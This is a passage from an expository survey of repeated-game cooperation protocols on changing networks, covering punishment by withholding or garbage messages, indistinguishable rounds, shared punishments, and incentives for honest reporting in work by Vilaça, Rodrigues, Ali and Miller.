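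The protocol is an equilibrium only if L is exactly 1. Suppose Dev responds with one more round of mutual withholding when he meets Ana in round 5. Each such round lowers her payoff by β − 1, so when δ = 0.95, L is 0.95²(β − 1), which equals 1 only when β is about 2.11. If β is lower, Ana gains by cheating Dev when she has never cheated anyone before. If β is higher, Ana gains by sending to Dev when she has cheated Ben and should withhold. A protocol meant for every β above 1 therefore cannot keep L at 1. For the same reason, first-order records are a borderline case in the message exchange.

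### Showing each side a different face

This argument assumes that L is the same whether or not Ana has cheated Ben. This holds because she can behave differently toward each side, using what Vilaça and Rodrigues call a dual evasive strategy.

Suppose she has cheated Ben, so the protocol requires her to withhold from Dev, but she would rather send to him. She can send, and from then on treat Dev and Eli as if she had never cheated anyone, while treating Ben and Carla as if she had withheld from Dev. If she has not cheated Ben but wants to cheat Dev, she can withhold from Dev and then treat him and Eli as if she had cheated Ben earlier and were now taking her punishment. Ben and Carla, meanwhile, see her follow the protocol throughout.

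An agent who cheats once and hides it has to keep one imaginary history of the game, but Ana now needs two, one for each side. She also has to invent the news that each side would expect to hear from the other. To do this, she works out what the other side might have done and picks among the possibilities with the probabilities that the protocol prescribes. Dev and Eli can't check her story with Ben and Carla, so their response depends only on what she shows them.

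The published proof is slightly incomplete. It assumes that any later punishment by Dev's side is enough to make a guilty Ana send, without comparing her loss from that punishment with the 1 she saves by withholding. Comparing both temptations, as in the table, repairs the argument except when L is exactly 1.

The general result covers any agent who is supposed to accept a punishment by withholding messages from a partner. The protocol fails if the agent cannot rule out being on a network where the others form two groups that can communicate only through it, and where it has so far dealt only with the group that does not include the partner. Vilaça adds that similar problems arise if only the punisher withholds messages, or if agents leave out part of a message instead of all of it.

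### Punishments that stop the news

Another disadvantage of withholding is that an agent who sends nothing also passes on no news. Suppose Ana cheats both Ben and Carla in round 1, Ben meets Carla in round 5, and Carla meets Ana in round 6. Suppose also that if Ben cheats Carla, the news can reach his later partners only if Carla tells Ana in round 6 and Ana passes it on. The protocol requires Carla and Ana to withhold from each other in that round, so Ben's later partners never learn that he cheated.

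If Carla withholds from Ana regardless, the news about Ben goes no further. Ben knows this in advance, because Ana cheated him too and he can work out that Carla will punish her. He can therefore cheat Carla safely.

If the protocol made an exception and required Carla to send to Ana whenever Ben has cheated her, Carla would do better to ignore what Ben did. She would save 1 by withholding from Ana, and her later partners, who never hear about Ben, would conclude that she was punishing Ana as required.

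Vilaça and Rodrigues prove that a bounded protocol with a gap of this kind is not an equilibrium, assuming that agents explain what they have seen by the fewest deviators and the simplest deviations. Withholding might still work if agents could identify the exchanges where it is safe, but this would complicate the protocol, and it is unclear whether agents with limited memory could do it.

### Demands that keep growing

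Demanding larger messages works in the penance protocol because Ana has to send the larger message before she receives any content. If both sides send at the same time, she receives her partner's content even if she refuses the demand. The only way to punish her for refusing is to demand more at a later meeting, and she can refuse that too.

The demands must grow with each refusal. Let x be the size of the message a partner demands, with an ordinary message counting as 1. Refusing saves Ana x. If she meets another informed partner one round later, that partner must demand at least 1 + x/δ to make the refusal unprofitable. At δ = 0.95, the smallest sufficient demand is 2.05 after one refusal, 14.4 after ten in a row and about 241 after fifty.

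No agent can upload an unlimited amount in one meeting. After enough refusals, Ana's partners can't raise their demands any further, so she faces no added punishment for refusing again. As Vilaça points out, Ana can therefore refuse every demand from the start and escape punishment for all her defections. If she will refuse the largest possible demand, the threat of it cannot deter her from refusing the one before it, and the same reasoning applies back to her first defection.

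### Two punishers for one defection

Vilaça and Rodrigues then consider symmetric protocols, in which agents always send messages of the same size. A partner punishes an offender by sending garbage in place of the content. This avoids the earlier problems. Ana has to send a full message in every exchange, so it doesn't matter whether she knows who has heard about her. Garbage messages can still carry news. A punisher saves nothing by punishing, so nobody has a reason to use punishment as an excuse. According to Vilaça, the streaming protocols of Li and colleagues already punish this way.

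The remaining difficulty is how often to punish. A defection saves Ana 1, and she loses β, the value of the content she would have received, with each garbage message. If a defection led to only 0.9 extra punishments on average, she would lose 0.99 at β = 1.1, less than she saved. Any other number below one also fails when β is close enough to 1. A protocol that works for every β above 1 must therefore add at least one expected punishment per defection.

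A second example, with only three agents, shows why this can lead to too many punishments. Ana meets Ben in round 1, and Ben meets Carla in round 2. In round 3, Ana may meet Ben, Carla or both. Suppose that round 3 is the last round in which anyone can punish Ana for what she did in round 1, and that agents see only their own links.

| Whom Ana meets in round 3 | Who has to punish her for cheating Ben | Punishments |
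|---|---|---|
| Only Ben | Ben | 1 |
| Only Carla | Carla | 1 |
| Ben and Carla | Both, because neither knows about the other | 2 |

If Ana meets only Ben, he has to punish her for certain, because no one else can. If she meets only Carla, Carla has to do it, so Ben must have told her in round 2, before either of them knew whom Ana would meet. When Ana meets them both, Ben sees exactly what he would see if he were her only partner, and so does Carla. Both punish her for a single defection. (The 2016 paper attaches the wrong labels to the networks at this step, but Vilaça's thesis has them right.)

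Ben and Carla can't solve the problem by agreeing in round 2 that only Ben will punish. If Ana then met only Carla, she would escape punishment. Tossing a coin to choose the punisher has the same drawback, because if Ana met only one of them, that person would punish her only half the time.

### How the debts pile up

An extra punishment does no harm in equilibrium, because nobody defects. But in the kind of equilibrium Vilaça and Rodrigues require, Ana must want to start cooperating whatever has happened before, even if she has cheated everyone she has ever met. The protocol must therefore be able to punish a constant defector for one more defection.

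Call the number of punishments that Ana can still expect, if she behaves from now on, her debt. A partner can punish her at most once per meeting. If she also defects at that meeting, she adds at least one punishment to her debt. While she keeps defecting, her debt never has to fall, and it rises whenever she meets the situation in the example:

| Kind of round | Punishments received, at most | Punishments added, at least | Smallest change in debt |
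|---|---|---|---|
| Two partners, and the punishers can coordinate | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One partner, and two punishers cannot coordinate | 1 | 2 | +1 |

Suppose a protocol must return to full cooperation within ten rounds of the last defection, and Ana never has more than two partners in a round. She can then be punished in at most 20 meetings before the deadline. After 21 rounds of the kind in the table's last row, she would owe at least 21 punishments, which is more than the protocol can deliver in time. Capping her debt wouldn't help, because once she reached the cap she could defect again without adding to it.

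The debt grows only if the punishers remain uncertain for long enough. If Ben and Carla could share what they knew while Ana still had other punishments to come, they could cancel one of these, and her defection in round 1 would add only one punishment overall. The argument also covers only deviations by Ana. If Ben failed to pass on the news, the protocol could allow the others to forgive her original defection, because she could not have counted on his failure when she decided to cheat.

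Accumulating punishments also cause trouble on fixed networks. Nava and Piccione (2013), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring*, study players who know only their own neighbours and have to treat them all alike. Each pair of neighbours counts the defections each still has to carry out as punishment. These counts must be able to grow without limit, or punishments could circulate around a loop of neighbours forever. But a player who discounts the future even slightly won't keep cooperating through a very long series of defections by a neighbour, because the cooperation that follows is too distant to be worth the wait. The scheme therefore works only for players who don't discount the future. For players who do, Nava and Piccione use a different scheme in which no count exceeds two, but they guarantee a return to full cooperation only on networks without loops.

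### When punishers know enough

Eventual distinguishability requires situations like the one in the three-agent example to stop at some point. Its definition uses Φ, the set of punishment opportunities that come within the window after any of the offender's exchanges from a given round on.

Take a network G and a round m in which the offender has k partners. Round m is indistinguishable if the agents think two other networks, G₁ and G₂, are also possible, and all of the following hold:

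- No punisher in Φ(G₁) can tell G₁ from G when its opportunity comes, and no punisher in Φ(G₂) can tell G₂ from G.
- Φ(G₁) and Φ(G₂) together make up Φ(G).
- Φ(G₁) and Φ(G₂) have fewer than k opportunities in common.

In round 3 of the example, Ana meets both Ben and Carla on network G, only Ben on G₁, and only Carla on G₂. With a window of three rounds, Φ(G₁) contains only Ben's opportunity and Φ(G₂) only Carla's. Ana has one partner in round 1, so k is 1, and the two sets have no opportunity in common, which makes round 1 indistinguishable.

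The adversary satisfies eventual distinguishability if, for some window, every possible network has only finitely many indistinguishable rounds for each agent. (The formal definitions require a single round after which no indistinguishable rounds occur on any network, but the proof needs a single network on which they recur forever.) Vilaça and Rodrigues prove that without this condition, no symmetric, bounded protocol can sustain cooperation for every β above 1.

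The proof generalises the count of Ana's debts. Suppose that she defects against all k of her partners in an indistinguishable round. On G₁ this has to add at least k punishments, and on G₂ it has to add at least k as well. On G, all the punishers act as they would on G₁ or G₂, because they can't tell the difference. Adding the two totals counts the shared opportunities twice, but there are at most k − 1 of these, and each can add at most one punishment. The increase on G is therefore at least

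k + k − (k − 1) = k + 1.

With three partners and two shared opportunities, for example, three defections add at least 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 punishments. Ana can receive at most k punishments in that round, so her debt rises by at least one. Her debt need not fall in any other round. If indistinguishable rounds keep occurring, it eventually exceeds the number of meetings she has within any fixed period, contradicting the assumption that the protocol is bounded.

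Finitely many indistinguishable rounds do not create this contradiction because they add only a finite amount to her debt, so the condition needs to hold only eventually.

The definition assumes that punishers know everything that could have reached them, even through Ana. But an offender who could lighten her punishment by claiming to have more partners has a reason to lie. The definition therefore counts some rounds as distinguishable even though real punishers might still be unsure which network they are in, so the theorem rules out fewer networks than the example may suggest.

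Vilaça and Rodrigues have a protocol that avoids all these failures, but it requires a better-connected network and agents who know how many partners each neighbour has. They leave open whether eventual distinguishability is enough for cooperation when these stronger requirements are not met.

### Punishments without a deadline

An unbounded protocol can use unlimited memory and let punishments last any length of time, so debts could grow without violating a deadline for cooperation to return. Vilaça and Rodrigues find that a weaker limit still applies, because no symmetric protocol works if indistinguishable rounds keep recurring within some fixed interval, such as at least once every 100 rounds. The corresponding condition, which they call frequent distinguishability, requires that for any number c, there be a window in which every agent on every possible network has at least one run of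 c consecutive rounds without an indistinguishable round.

The limit remains because of discounting. Punishments in the very distant future hardly affect Ana's choice, so nearly all of the deterrent still has to come within some long but finite period. Within that period, each round of defections must add almost as many punishments as before, with a shortfall of at most some small amount ε. In a stretch of c rounds that includes one indistinguishable round, her debt then grows by at least

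1 − (c + 1)ε.

With c = 100 and ε = 0.005, this is about 0.5 per 100 rounds. It is slower than under a bounded protocol, but the debt still outgrows the number of meetings in the period.

If indistinguishable rounds recur at ever longer intervals, say in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the first theorem rules out every bounded symmetric protocol. The second theorem does not apply, so a protocol with unlimited memory might still succeed.

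### If agents know what the content is worth

Both theorems assume that one protocol must work for every β above 1. Because of this requirement, each defection has to add a full punishment, or almost a full one, and there are no spare meetings in which to work off a surplus. Neither the paper nor the thesis examines what happens if agents know β, but the three-agent example is simple enough to calculate.

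Suppose everyone knows that β = 2. One punishment then costs Ana twice what she saves by cheating Ben, so it can deter her without being certain. If it comes two rounds later, a punisher has to act only with probability 1/(2δ²), which is 0.51 at δ = 0.99. Ben and Carla can each punish with that probability without knowing whether the other is meeting Ana. She then expects 0.51 punishments if she meets one of them, which is just enough to deter her, and 1.02 if she meets both.

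A constant defector's ledger also changes. The next table repeats the earlier calculation for several known values of β, with δ = 0.99 and every punishment coming two rounds after the defection. An ordinary round has two partners whose defections the punishers can punish without duplication. The changes assume that partners punish Ana at every meeting while she has a debt.

| β | Chance that each punisher acts | Change in debt in a round like the example | Change in debt in an ordinary round | Ordinary rounds needed to clear the increase |
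|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 97% | +0.94 | −0.06 | 16.7 |
| 1.2 | 85% | +0.70 | −0.30 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 68% | +0.36 | −0.64 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 51% | +0.02 | −0.98 | 0.02 |

At β = 2, one ordinary round could clear the surplus from almost 50 rounds like the one in the example. At β = 1.05, clearing the surplus from one such round takes about 17 ordinary rounds, so debts pile up if there is more than one indistinguishable round for about every 17 ordinary ones.

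The general proof fails at the same point. If β is known and agents are very patient, k defections have to add only k/β punishments on each of the two networks. The increase on G is then at least 2k/β − (k − 1). At β = 2 this is 1, which is no more than the k punishments Ana can receive in that round, so the proof no longer shows that her debt must grow. This doesn't prove that a working protocol exists on every such network, since the punishments also have to reach her in time and in the right meetings. But it does mean that the theorem applies to protocols for exchanges that may be barely worthwhile, rather than to every protocol on these networks.

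The designer needs only a reliable lower limit on β, because a protocol that punishes often enough to deter defection at β = 2 deters it more strongly if the content is worth more.

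## How can several punishers share out one punishment?

In the three-agent example, Ben and Carla both punish Ana for a single defection because neither knows whether the other is meeting her too. If each could see how many partners Ana has in that round, they could share one punishment between them. A sole partner would always send her garbage, and two partners would each do so with probability one half, so the expected number of punishments would be one in both cases. Vilaça and Rodrigues build a protocol on this idea. It works for every β above 1 if agents are patient enough, so its designer doesn't have to know what the content is worth.

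To share out one punishment, the punishers have to stay in touch with each other as well as know how many partners the defector has. Suppose Ana, the defector, meets Ben in round 3 and Carla in round 4. Each is her only partner at the time, so both punish her in full. If Ben also met Carla in round 3, he could tell her not to punish Ana, and Carla could send Ana content as usual. The punishers can't rely on Ana to carry their messages.

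### Connected without the offender

The protocol requires connectivity with known degrees. In every round of every network that agents think possible, removing any one agent must leave the others connected, directly or through one another. Each agent must also know, before it sends anything, the degree of each of its partners, which is the number of partners that partner has in that round.

A ring meets the first part because removing one agent leaves the others connected in a line. Removing the agent at the centre of a star cuts all the others off from each other, so a star doesn't meet it. In a group of three or more, each agent must have at least two partners in every round, since removing an agent's only partner would isolate that agent.

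Vilaça and Rodrigues adapted the condition from Kuhn, Lynch and Oshman, whose model requires only that the whole network be connected in each round. Lynch (2025) recalls in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* that machines in that model don't even know who their neighbours are when they broadcast. The first part of the condition also matches the requirement in Benso's theorem for fixed networks, except that here the links can change completely from one round to the next.

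Suppose Ana cheats Ben in round 1, and we ignore her links from then on. The other agents are still connected without her, so as long as some of them haven't heard the news, at least one link joins an agent who has heard to one who hasn't. At least one more agent therefore hears in each later round. The news has to reach n − 2 agents besides Ana and Ben, so everyone knows by the end of round n − 1.

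The news can take this long even if no two agents are ever more than two links apart. Suppose Ana meets everyone in every round, while the others form a star around someone who has not yet heard. Only the agent at the centre can learn the news that round, because the rest hear only from the centre and from Ana. If a different uninformed agent is at the centre each round, the news reaches one new agent per round.

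### Keeping a common count

In the protocol, agents keep a count of the punishments that each of the others still has to receive. They also keep reports for the last n rounds on who met whom and who failed to send a message. They attach all of this to every message and ignore whatever a partner says about itself. The description here follows Vilaça's thesis. (The pseudocode in the 2016 paper swaps the instructions to cooperate and to punish. It also adds a punishment for each of the offender's partners in the round, even if the offender cheated only one.)

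The agents divide the rounds into n separate series, much like Ellison's interleaved games. With five agents, Ana's behaviour in round 3 affects how others treat her in rounds 8, 13, 18 and so on, while her behaviour in round 4 affects rounds 9, 14 and 19. By round 8, all the others know whom Ana met in round 3, whom she cheated, and how many punishments were already pending, so they all arrive at the same count. Until then, even Ben goes on sending her content, unless a punishment is due from another series.

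Let P be Ana's count for the current round, d the number of her partners, and y the number of partners she cheats in this round. Each partner sends her garbage with probability

min(1, P/d),

so she expects P punishments if she has enough partners, and d otherwise. Her count for the round n rounds later is then

max(0, P − d) + y.

Suppose Ana cheats two partners in round 3, when nothing is pending, so her count for round 8 is 2. The table shows what happens in round 8 if she cheats nobody in that round.

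| Ana's partners in round 8 | Chance that each sends garbage | Expected punishments | Count for round 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 67% | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

In one case out of 16, all four of Ana's partners send content, and equally often all four send garbage. Her count falls to zero whatever they send, because only the expected number of punishments matters for her decision in round 3, so nobody has to report who actually punished her.

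With one partner, she receives one punishment in round 8 and carries the other over to round 13. If she then has four partners, each sends garbage with probability one quarter. In a group of five, the connectivity condition rules out the last row, but the protocol can also run under a looser condition that allows it.

This way of counting keeps a constant defector's pending punishments from growing without limit. If Ana has at least d punishments pending, all d of her partners punish her, and cheating them all adds d new punishments, so her count stays the same. If she has fewer pending, the old ones are cleared and at most d new ones replace them. Either way, the count never exceeds n − 1, the largest number of partners she can have. Each defection still adds one punishment, even for an agent who has cheated everyone so far.

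Vilaça proves that the protocol is an oblivious-adversary equilibrium by comparing what happens to Ana after she cheats y partners with what would have happened if she had cooperated. Ana can't affect how the others record her defections, because nobody needs her to pass on reports and nobody believes what she reports about herself. Cheating raises her count in the affected series by y after n rounds and leaves her counts in the other series unchanged. She eventually receives y more punishments on average, and no later round goes better for her than if she had cooperated.

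### How long the wait can be

If Ana cheats one partner and has no other punishment pending, she expects to be punished once, n rounds later. The wait is longer if she cheats many partners in one round and then meets only a few. Suppose she cheats all nine others in a group of ten in round 1. If she meets all nine again in round 11, they all punish her then. If she has only two partners in rounds 11, 21, 31 and so on, she can receive only two punishments in each of those rounds, and the last comes in round 51.

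Vilaça's proof uses a simpler and more cautious limit. The count is at most n − 1 and falls by at least one every n rounds once Ana stops cheating, so all the extra punishments arrive within n² rounds. Each defection saves her 1 and costs her at least δ^(n²)·β. The protocol therefore deters her if

δ^(n²)·β ≥ 1.

The table gives the smallest sufficient δ for β = 2.

| Longest wait for a punishment | 10 agents | 100 agents |
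|---|---|---|
| n rounds | 0.933 | 0.9931 |
| About n²/2 rounds, the most possible with at least two partners | 0.986 | 0.99986 |
| n² rounds, the limit in the proof | 0.9931 | 0.99993 |

With 100 agents, the game must last more than 14,000 rounds on average (last row), or about four hours if a round takes a second. Agents must be even more patient when the content is less valuable. With ten agents and β = 1.1, the limit in the proof requires δ to be at least 0.99905, which means an average game of about 1,050 rounds instead of 145.

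The first row applies when everyone always has the same number of partners and nobody has inflated the counts. Ana then can't cheat more partners in one round than she will have n rounds later, so nothing carries over. The demanding values in the other rows arise because the number of partners varies a lot in some networks and because Ana must want to stop cheating however much punishment is already pending.

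Long delays occur in fixed networks as well as changing ones. Benso's protocol for fixed networks also takes a number of rounds that grows with the square of the group's size. On a ring of ten players, it sets aside 119 rounds for spreading a deviator's name, because players might lie about who deviated.

### What the messages have to carry

Each message contains about n³ reports, one for every pair of agents in each of the last n rounds, and about n² counts. That is roughly 1,000 reports for ten agents, which is trivial, but a million for 100 agents. Each report takes two bits, since it has one of three values (no meeting, cooperation or defection), so a million reports take up 250 kilobytes. Every agent sends a message this size to every partner in every round.

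The reports also lower the effective value of β, because Vilaça measures the benefit against the cost of the whole exchange, including the reports. Suppose agents swap one-megabyte files worth twice what they cost to send. With 100 agents, the reports lower β from 2 to about 1.6. With 200 agents, the reports take up two megabytes, and the exchange is no longer worthwhile.

Both the delays and the messages shrink if news about an agent stays near that agent. In clustered networks, such as social networks, people who deal with Ana also tend to deal with each other. Her partners in one round may then be able to inform everyone who will be her partner a few rounds later, without waiting for the news to cross the whole population.

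Suppose 10,000 agents stand in a circle, and each deals in every round with the two nearest agents on each side. If Ana cheats the agent two places to her left in round 10, that agent tells Ana's immediate left-hand neighbour in round 11. That neighbour tells Ana's immediate right-hand neighbour in round 12, who tells the agent two places to her right in round 13. All four of her partners can act on the news in round 14, so the series can repeat every four rounds instead of every 10,000. Everyone has four partners in every round, so nothing carries over, and for β = 2 a discount factor of about 0.84 is enough.

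In general, let ρ be the number of rounds that an agent's partners need to inform its later partners, and let c be the largest number of agents whose news can reach any one agent in that time. Vilaça finds that punishments take at most about cρ rounds and messages carry about ρc² reports. In the circle, ρ is 4 and c is 13, so the limits are 52 rounds and 676 reports. The basic protocol would have a limit of 100 million rounds, and each message would carry a trillion reports.

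Shorter messages could let Ana crowd out true reports about her by flooding the network with invented ones. Messages must still have a fixed size, because otherwise agents would save bandwidth by passing on as little news as possible, so agents with too many reports to pass on have to discard some. Vilaça and Rodrigues prevent the flooding by requiring whoever issues a report to sign it. Ana can't forge other agents' signatures, so she can't invent enough reports to crowd out the true ones.

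### When an agent can lie about its partners

In some software-maintained overlays, all agents have the same number of partners, so each agent knows how many the others have. Vilaça presents his result as a generalisation of the experiments by Li and colleagues, whose streaming protocols run on connected overlays of this kind. In other networks, agents would have to ask each other, and Ana would have a reason to exaggerate, because the more partners she claims to have, the less likely each one is to punish her.

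Suppose partners first state their degrees (how many partners they each have) and then swap content. Take ten agents, with β equal to 2, and suppose Ana has one partner and one pending punishment. If she tells the truth, her partner is certain to send her garbage. If she claims to have nine partners, the chance falls to one in nine, which raises her expected benefit from 0 to about 1.78. If agents include the stated degrees in their reports, the others can discover the lie and punish her once more later. She would then lose 2, which is more than she gained by lying, so a patient Ana would not lie.

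But she can also defect by withholding her content when she lies. This raises her payoff by another 1, for a total gain of 2.78, which is more than she loses from one later punishment, however patient she is. Combining the lie with a defection benefits her whenever β is less than n − 1. It also works with two partners, the fewest the connectivity condition allows. If she has two pending punishments and claims nine partners, she gains about 2.56 from each partner she deceives and cheats.

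Vilaça and Rodrigues reject giving Ana two later punishments, one for the lie and one for the defection. Her partner can punish her only once per meeting, so her outstanding punishments could accumulate again.

They solve the problem by sending the key last, as in the penance protocol. Partners first send each other encrypted content and reports, then state their degrees, and finally send their keys. To punish, a partner sends a worthless key instead of the real one. Ana can then combine the lie only with withholding her key, which saves her just its cost, κ. One later punishment is enough if

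κ < β/(n − 1).

In the example, κ must be less than about 0.22. For 32-byte keys and one-megabyte files, the condition holds in groups of up to about 60,000 agents.

Ana's loss from lying only slightly exceeds her gain, however. She gains 1.78 at once and loses 2 ten rounds later, so the loss deters her only if δ is at least 0.988. Deterring an ordinary defection with the same delay requires a δ of only 0.933. The partners also need time to send three messages each way, as in the penance protocol, whereas the version with known degrees requires only one.

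### Between the necessary and the sufficient condition

Eventual distinguishability is necessary for a symmetric, bounded protocol that works for every β above 1, and connectivity with known degrees is sufficient. The second condition is much stronger than the first. Suppose Ana and Ben meet in every round, and so do Carla and Dev, but the two pairs never mix. This network is never connected, yet cooperation is easy to sustain. A cheated agent sends garbage at the next meeting, which deters cheating if δβ is at least 1. The same rule works wherever partners always meet again within a fixed number of rounds, and nobody has to know anyone's degree.

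Cases where victims need help from third parties are harder. Vilaça and Rodrigues note that these third parties don't all have to be connected in every round. If agents know their partners' degrees, it is enough that an agent's partners in any round can get news to all its partners a fixed number of rounds later, without the agent's help. This looser condition makes the shorter delays in clustered networks possible.

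Vilaça and Rodrigues left open what happens when agents meet this looser condition only some of the time, or know their partners' degrees only in some rounds. Indistinguishable rounds might eventually stop in such a network, in which case the impossibility theorem would not apply, but the protocol might not work either. No later work appears to have answered even part of this question for changing networks.

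Benso's result closes a similar gap for fixed networks, where one condition is both necessary and sufficient. The condition is necessary in the sense that without it the folk theorem fails for some games. Cooperation can still survive in other games, as the two separate pairs illustrate. Benso's players can also send each other messages without losing any payoff, whereas sending a message lowers the sender's payoff in the message exchange.

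## Why would anyone report a defection honestly?

Every protocol for networks that change relies on several agents to respond to a defection. When Ana cheats Ben, Ben has to tell Carla, Carla has to tell Dev, and Carla and Dev have to punish Ana when they meet her. Each step needs its own incentive. Carla may do better by exploiting the news than by passing it on, and Dev may lose by punishing. Even Ben, whose part seems the easiest to secure because he has a grievance, may gain by keeping the news to himself.

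### A victim with something to hide

Ali and Miller show this with three people who work together in pairs. Each pair meets at random times. The partners first talk, one after the other in random order, and then each chooses how hard to work. Effort a lowers the worker's payoff by a² and raises the partner's by a + a². If both choose a, each earns a. If one shirks, the shirker earns a + a² and the other loses a², so shirking is more tempting when the partner works harder. The third person can't see whether the other two have met or what they did. When people talk, they can leave out past meetings, but they can't invent or alter them.

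Let λ be the rate at which each pair meets and r the rate at which people discount the future. If r is the chance per month that the game ends, each pair can expect λ/r more meetings. Suppose λ/r is 10.

If the effort level is a and only Ben punishes Ana for shirking, she gains a² at once and loses a at each of ten later meetings with him. She works as long as a² ≤ 10a, so the pair can sustain an effort of up to 10. If everyone had to reveal everything, she would also lose a at each of ten meetings with Carla, and the limit would be 20.

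Suppose victims always report but offenders stay silent. Ana then has a 48 per cent chance of meeting Carla before Carla meets Ben, in which case she can cheat Carla as well. This lowers the limit to about 13.2, which is still better than 10.

Under permanent ostracism, innocent people tell each other everything and never again cooperate with anyone who has cheated. Suppose Ben knows that Ana has cheated, and he meets Carla, who speaks first and mentions no cheating. If he tells her, they both shun Ana for good. Neither can then count on Ana to punish the other, so Ben and Carla can sustain an effort of only 10. Ben earns 10 at this meeting and 100 at later ones, or 110 in all.

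If Ben says nothing, Carla works at 13.2 because she believes he still has a relationship with Ana to lose. He can then shirk and earn 13.2 + 13.2², or about 188. This ends his last working relationship, but he still earns far more than he would by being honest. He tells the truth only if the effort level a satisfies a + a² ≤ 110, so a can be at most 10. Ben and Carla could have sustained that effort without Ana's help.

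Ali and Miller let people choose how much effort to put in because the result would be trivial if effort were fixed. Either two people could sustain that effort alone and would need no third party, or they couldn't, and the two innocent people would have to stop cooperating as soon as they excluded the defector.

### How far the result reaches

The same limit applies to groups of any size. Suppose that Ben and Carla work harder than they could without third parties, and that everybody else has cheated Ben since he last dealt with her. He is then in the same position as in the group of three and prefers to hide what he knows. In a group of ten, eight people would have to cheat Ben in quick succession, which hardly ever happens. But permanent ostracism, as Ali and Miller define it, requires honesty even then. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out norms that let people stop being honest or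 cooperating after a run of defections. In a later paper, Ali and Miller suggest that innocent traders might stop dealing even with each other once the community has excluded several people.

The result also depends on meetings being private. If everyone knew that Ana and Ben had met, Carla could treat Ben's silence as a sign that something had gone wrong. He would have to show her what happened, and permanent ostracism would work again. Ali and Miller suggest that partners could sign and time-stamp a notice of each meeting in a public register. The register would not help if people could prove only when they met, because Ana and Ben would both prefer to say that all went well.

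Carla could promise Ben better terms in return for reporting, and this could support more effort than 10, but the benefit is limited. Ali and Miller show in their online appendix that, in symmetric games with symmetric play, nobody can earn more from a partnership than in their own most favourable arrangement without third parties. They also find that permanent ostracism can do slightly better when people meet in fixed rounds, though the advantage vanishes as the rounds get shorter.

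### Letting offenders back in

Forgiveness gives Ben a reason to stay honest. If Ana will eventually return to the group, he can look forward to working with her again. If he cheats Carla in the meantime, he will have to wait to be readmitted himself and might miss some of that work.

In Ali and Miller's scheme, each person has a separate public clock that rings at random. When an offender's clock rings, everyone treats the offender as innocent again. Innocent partners always work at the same level, whatever they have heard about others, so a first victim loses nothing by reporting. The scheme beats permanent ostracism if r < 2λ(n − 3), where n is the number of people. A group of three can't meet this condition, but a group of four meets it easily when λ/r is 10.

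The clocks have to be separate. If they all rang together, Ben and Ana would regain good standing at the same moment, so Ben would lose none of his future work with Ana by cheating Carla. According to the appendix, there would then be no improvement on bilateral punishment.

Forgiveness also makes the first offence more tempting, so it must be rare. The appendix's conditions give these results for λ = 1 and r = 0.1 per month:

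| Group size | Effort without third parties | Best effort with random forgiveness | Effort if everyone had to reveal everything | Chance of readmission before the game ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 10.6 | 30 | 13% |
| 20 | 10 | 17.8 | 190 | 6% |

A small chance of readmission is enough in the larger group because Ben may have many excluded partners who might return. Even so, the scheme achieves only a small part of what full disclosure would.

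For three people, Ali and Miller have a better scheme, in which Ana can work to regain her good standing. Once both of the others know what she did, she works at an effort of 16.7 for one of them, who does nothing in return. She loses 278 by doing this, exactly what good standing is worth to her, so the threat is as severe as permanent exclusion. Ben gains from the scheme because he may be the one she works for, and he can then work with her again. Reporting her and staying honest is worth about 412 to him, compared with 371 for reporting her and then cheating Carla, and 188 for hiding what Ana did and cheating Carla. The group can therefore sustain the effort of 13.2 that was possible when victims always reported. Ali and Miller could not extend this scheme to four people, because they may not all know who is guilty.

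### Passing the news around a circle

Lippert and Spagnolo's *Networks of Relations* (2004) studies the next step, in which agents pass the news on. Agents have lasting relationships with fixed neighbours, and messages travel only between neighbours who are still cooperating. As in Ali and Miller's model, an agent can withhold evidence but can't make it up.

Suppose agents sit in a circle, and each values the relationship with its left-hand neighbour but would gain by cheating its right-hand neighbour if doing so had no further consequences. The risk of losing the relationship on the left keeps each agent from cheating. If Ana cheats Ben, who sits to her right, and the agents never forgive, Ben loses the relationship that kept him honest. He could warn Carla, on his other side, but he does better by cheating her. She then cheats her own right-hand neighbour, and so on until Ana's left-hand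 neighbour cheats Ana.

The punishment does arrive, but only as fast as the defections spread. In a circle of c agents it takes c − 2 rounds, even if a message could travel that far in one. If permanently losing the left-hand neighbour's cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by 1, the threat of that loss can deter net gains of up to δ^(c−2) from cheating the right-hand neighbour. At δ = 0.95, the limit is 0.81 for six agents and 0.40 for twenty. If messages crossed two links per round and agents passed them on, the limit for twenty agents would rise to about 0.63.

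Lippert and Spagnolo again use forgiveness to get agents to pass messages on. The offender cooperates for a set number of rounds while its neighbours defect against it, and then everyone returns to cooperation. Ben keeps a relationship worth protecting, so he warns Carla instead of cheating her. The abstract of the published version, Lippert and Spagnolo (2011), *Networks of relations and Word-of-Mouth Communication*, likewise states that contagion discourages reports and so delays punishment.

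Forgiveness also makes agents more willing to punish. Without it, an agent who values both neighbours may refuse to cheat an innocent one just to keep the wave of defections going, and Ana may then escape punishment. So a few especially good relationships can undermine cooperation in the rest of the circle. When the offender has to cooperate while the neighbours defect, the neighbours profit from punishing and have no reason to refuse.

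### Witnesses who have nothing to gain

Ben hides Ana's offence because the truth would make Carla trust him less. This motive disappears if Carla doesn't need to trust him. *Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (Ali and Miller, 2020) applies this idea to buyers and sellers. Traders in its model can say anything, true or false, both when they trade and when they meet others on their own side of the market.

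If payment and delivery happen at the same time, both sides can cheat, and permanent ostracism again supports no more trade than bilateral punishment. If the buyer pays first, the seller can withhold delivery when payment doesn't arrive, so only the seller can gain by cheating. A buyer gets the same terms whatever he says about other sellers, so he has no reason to lie.

The size of the difference depends on how often people trade. Suppose each buyer can expect one more deal with each seller, and quality is measured by production cost as a share of the goods' value to the buyer. With simultaneous exchange, traders can sustain a cost share of 25 per cent. If the buyer pays first, this rises to 50 per cent even without third parties. With ten buyers who hear of every offence immediately, it rises to 91 per cent. Slower news would lower the last figure, since a dishonest seller could cheat several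 buyers before the others found out.

Sellers might still lie about their competitors. Ali and Miller assume in their main result that one seller's trade doesn't affect another's. Where it does, they propose relying only on buyers' reports, which spread more slowly and therefore support less trade.

This fits well with Vilaça's multi-step exchanges, where only the agent who sends last needs to fear later punishment. The agent who sends first could also be the more reliable witness.

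### When honesty is free but unrewarded

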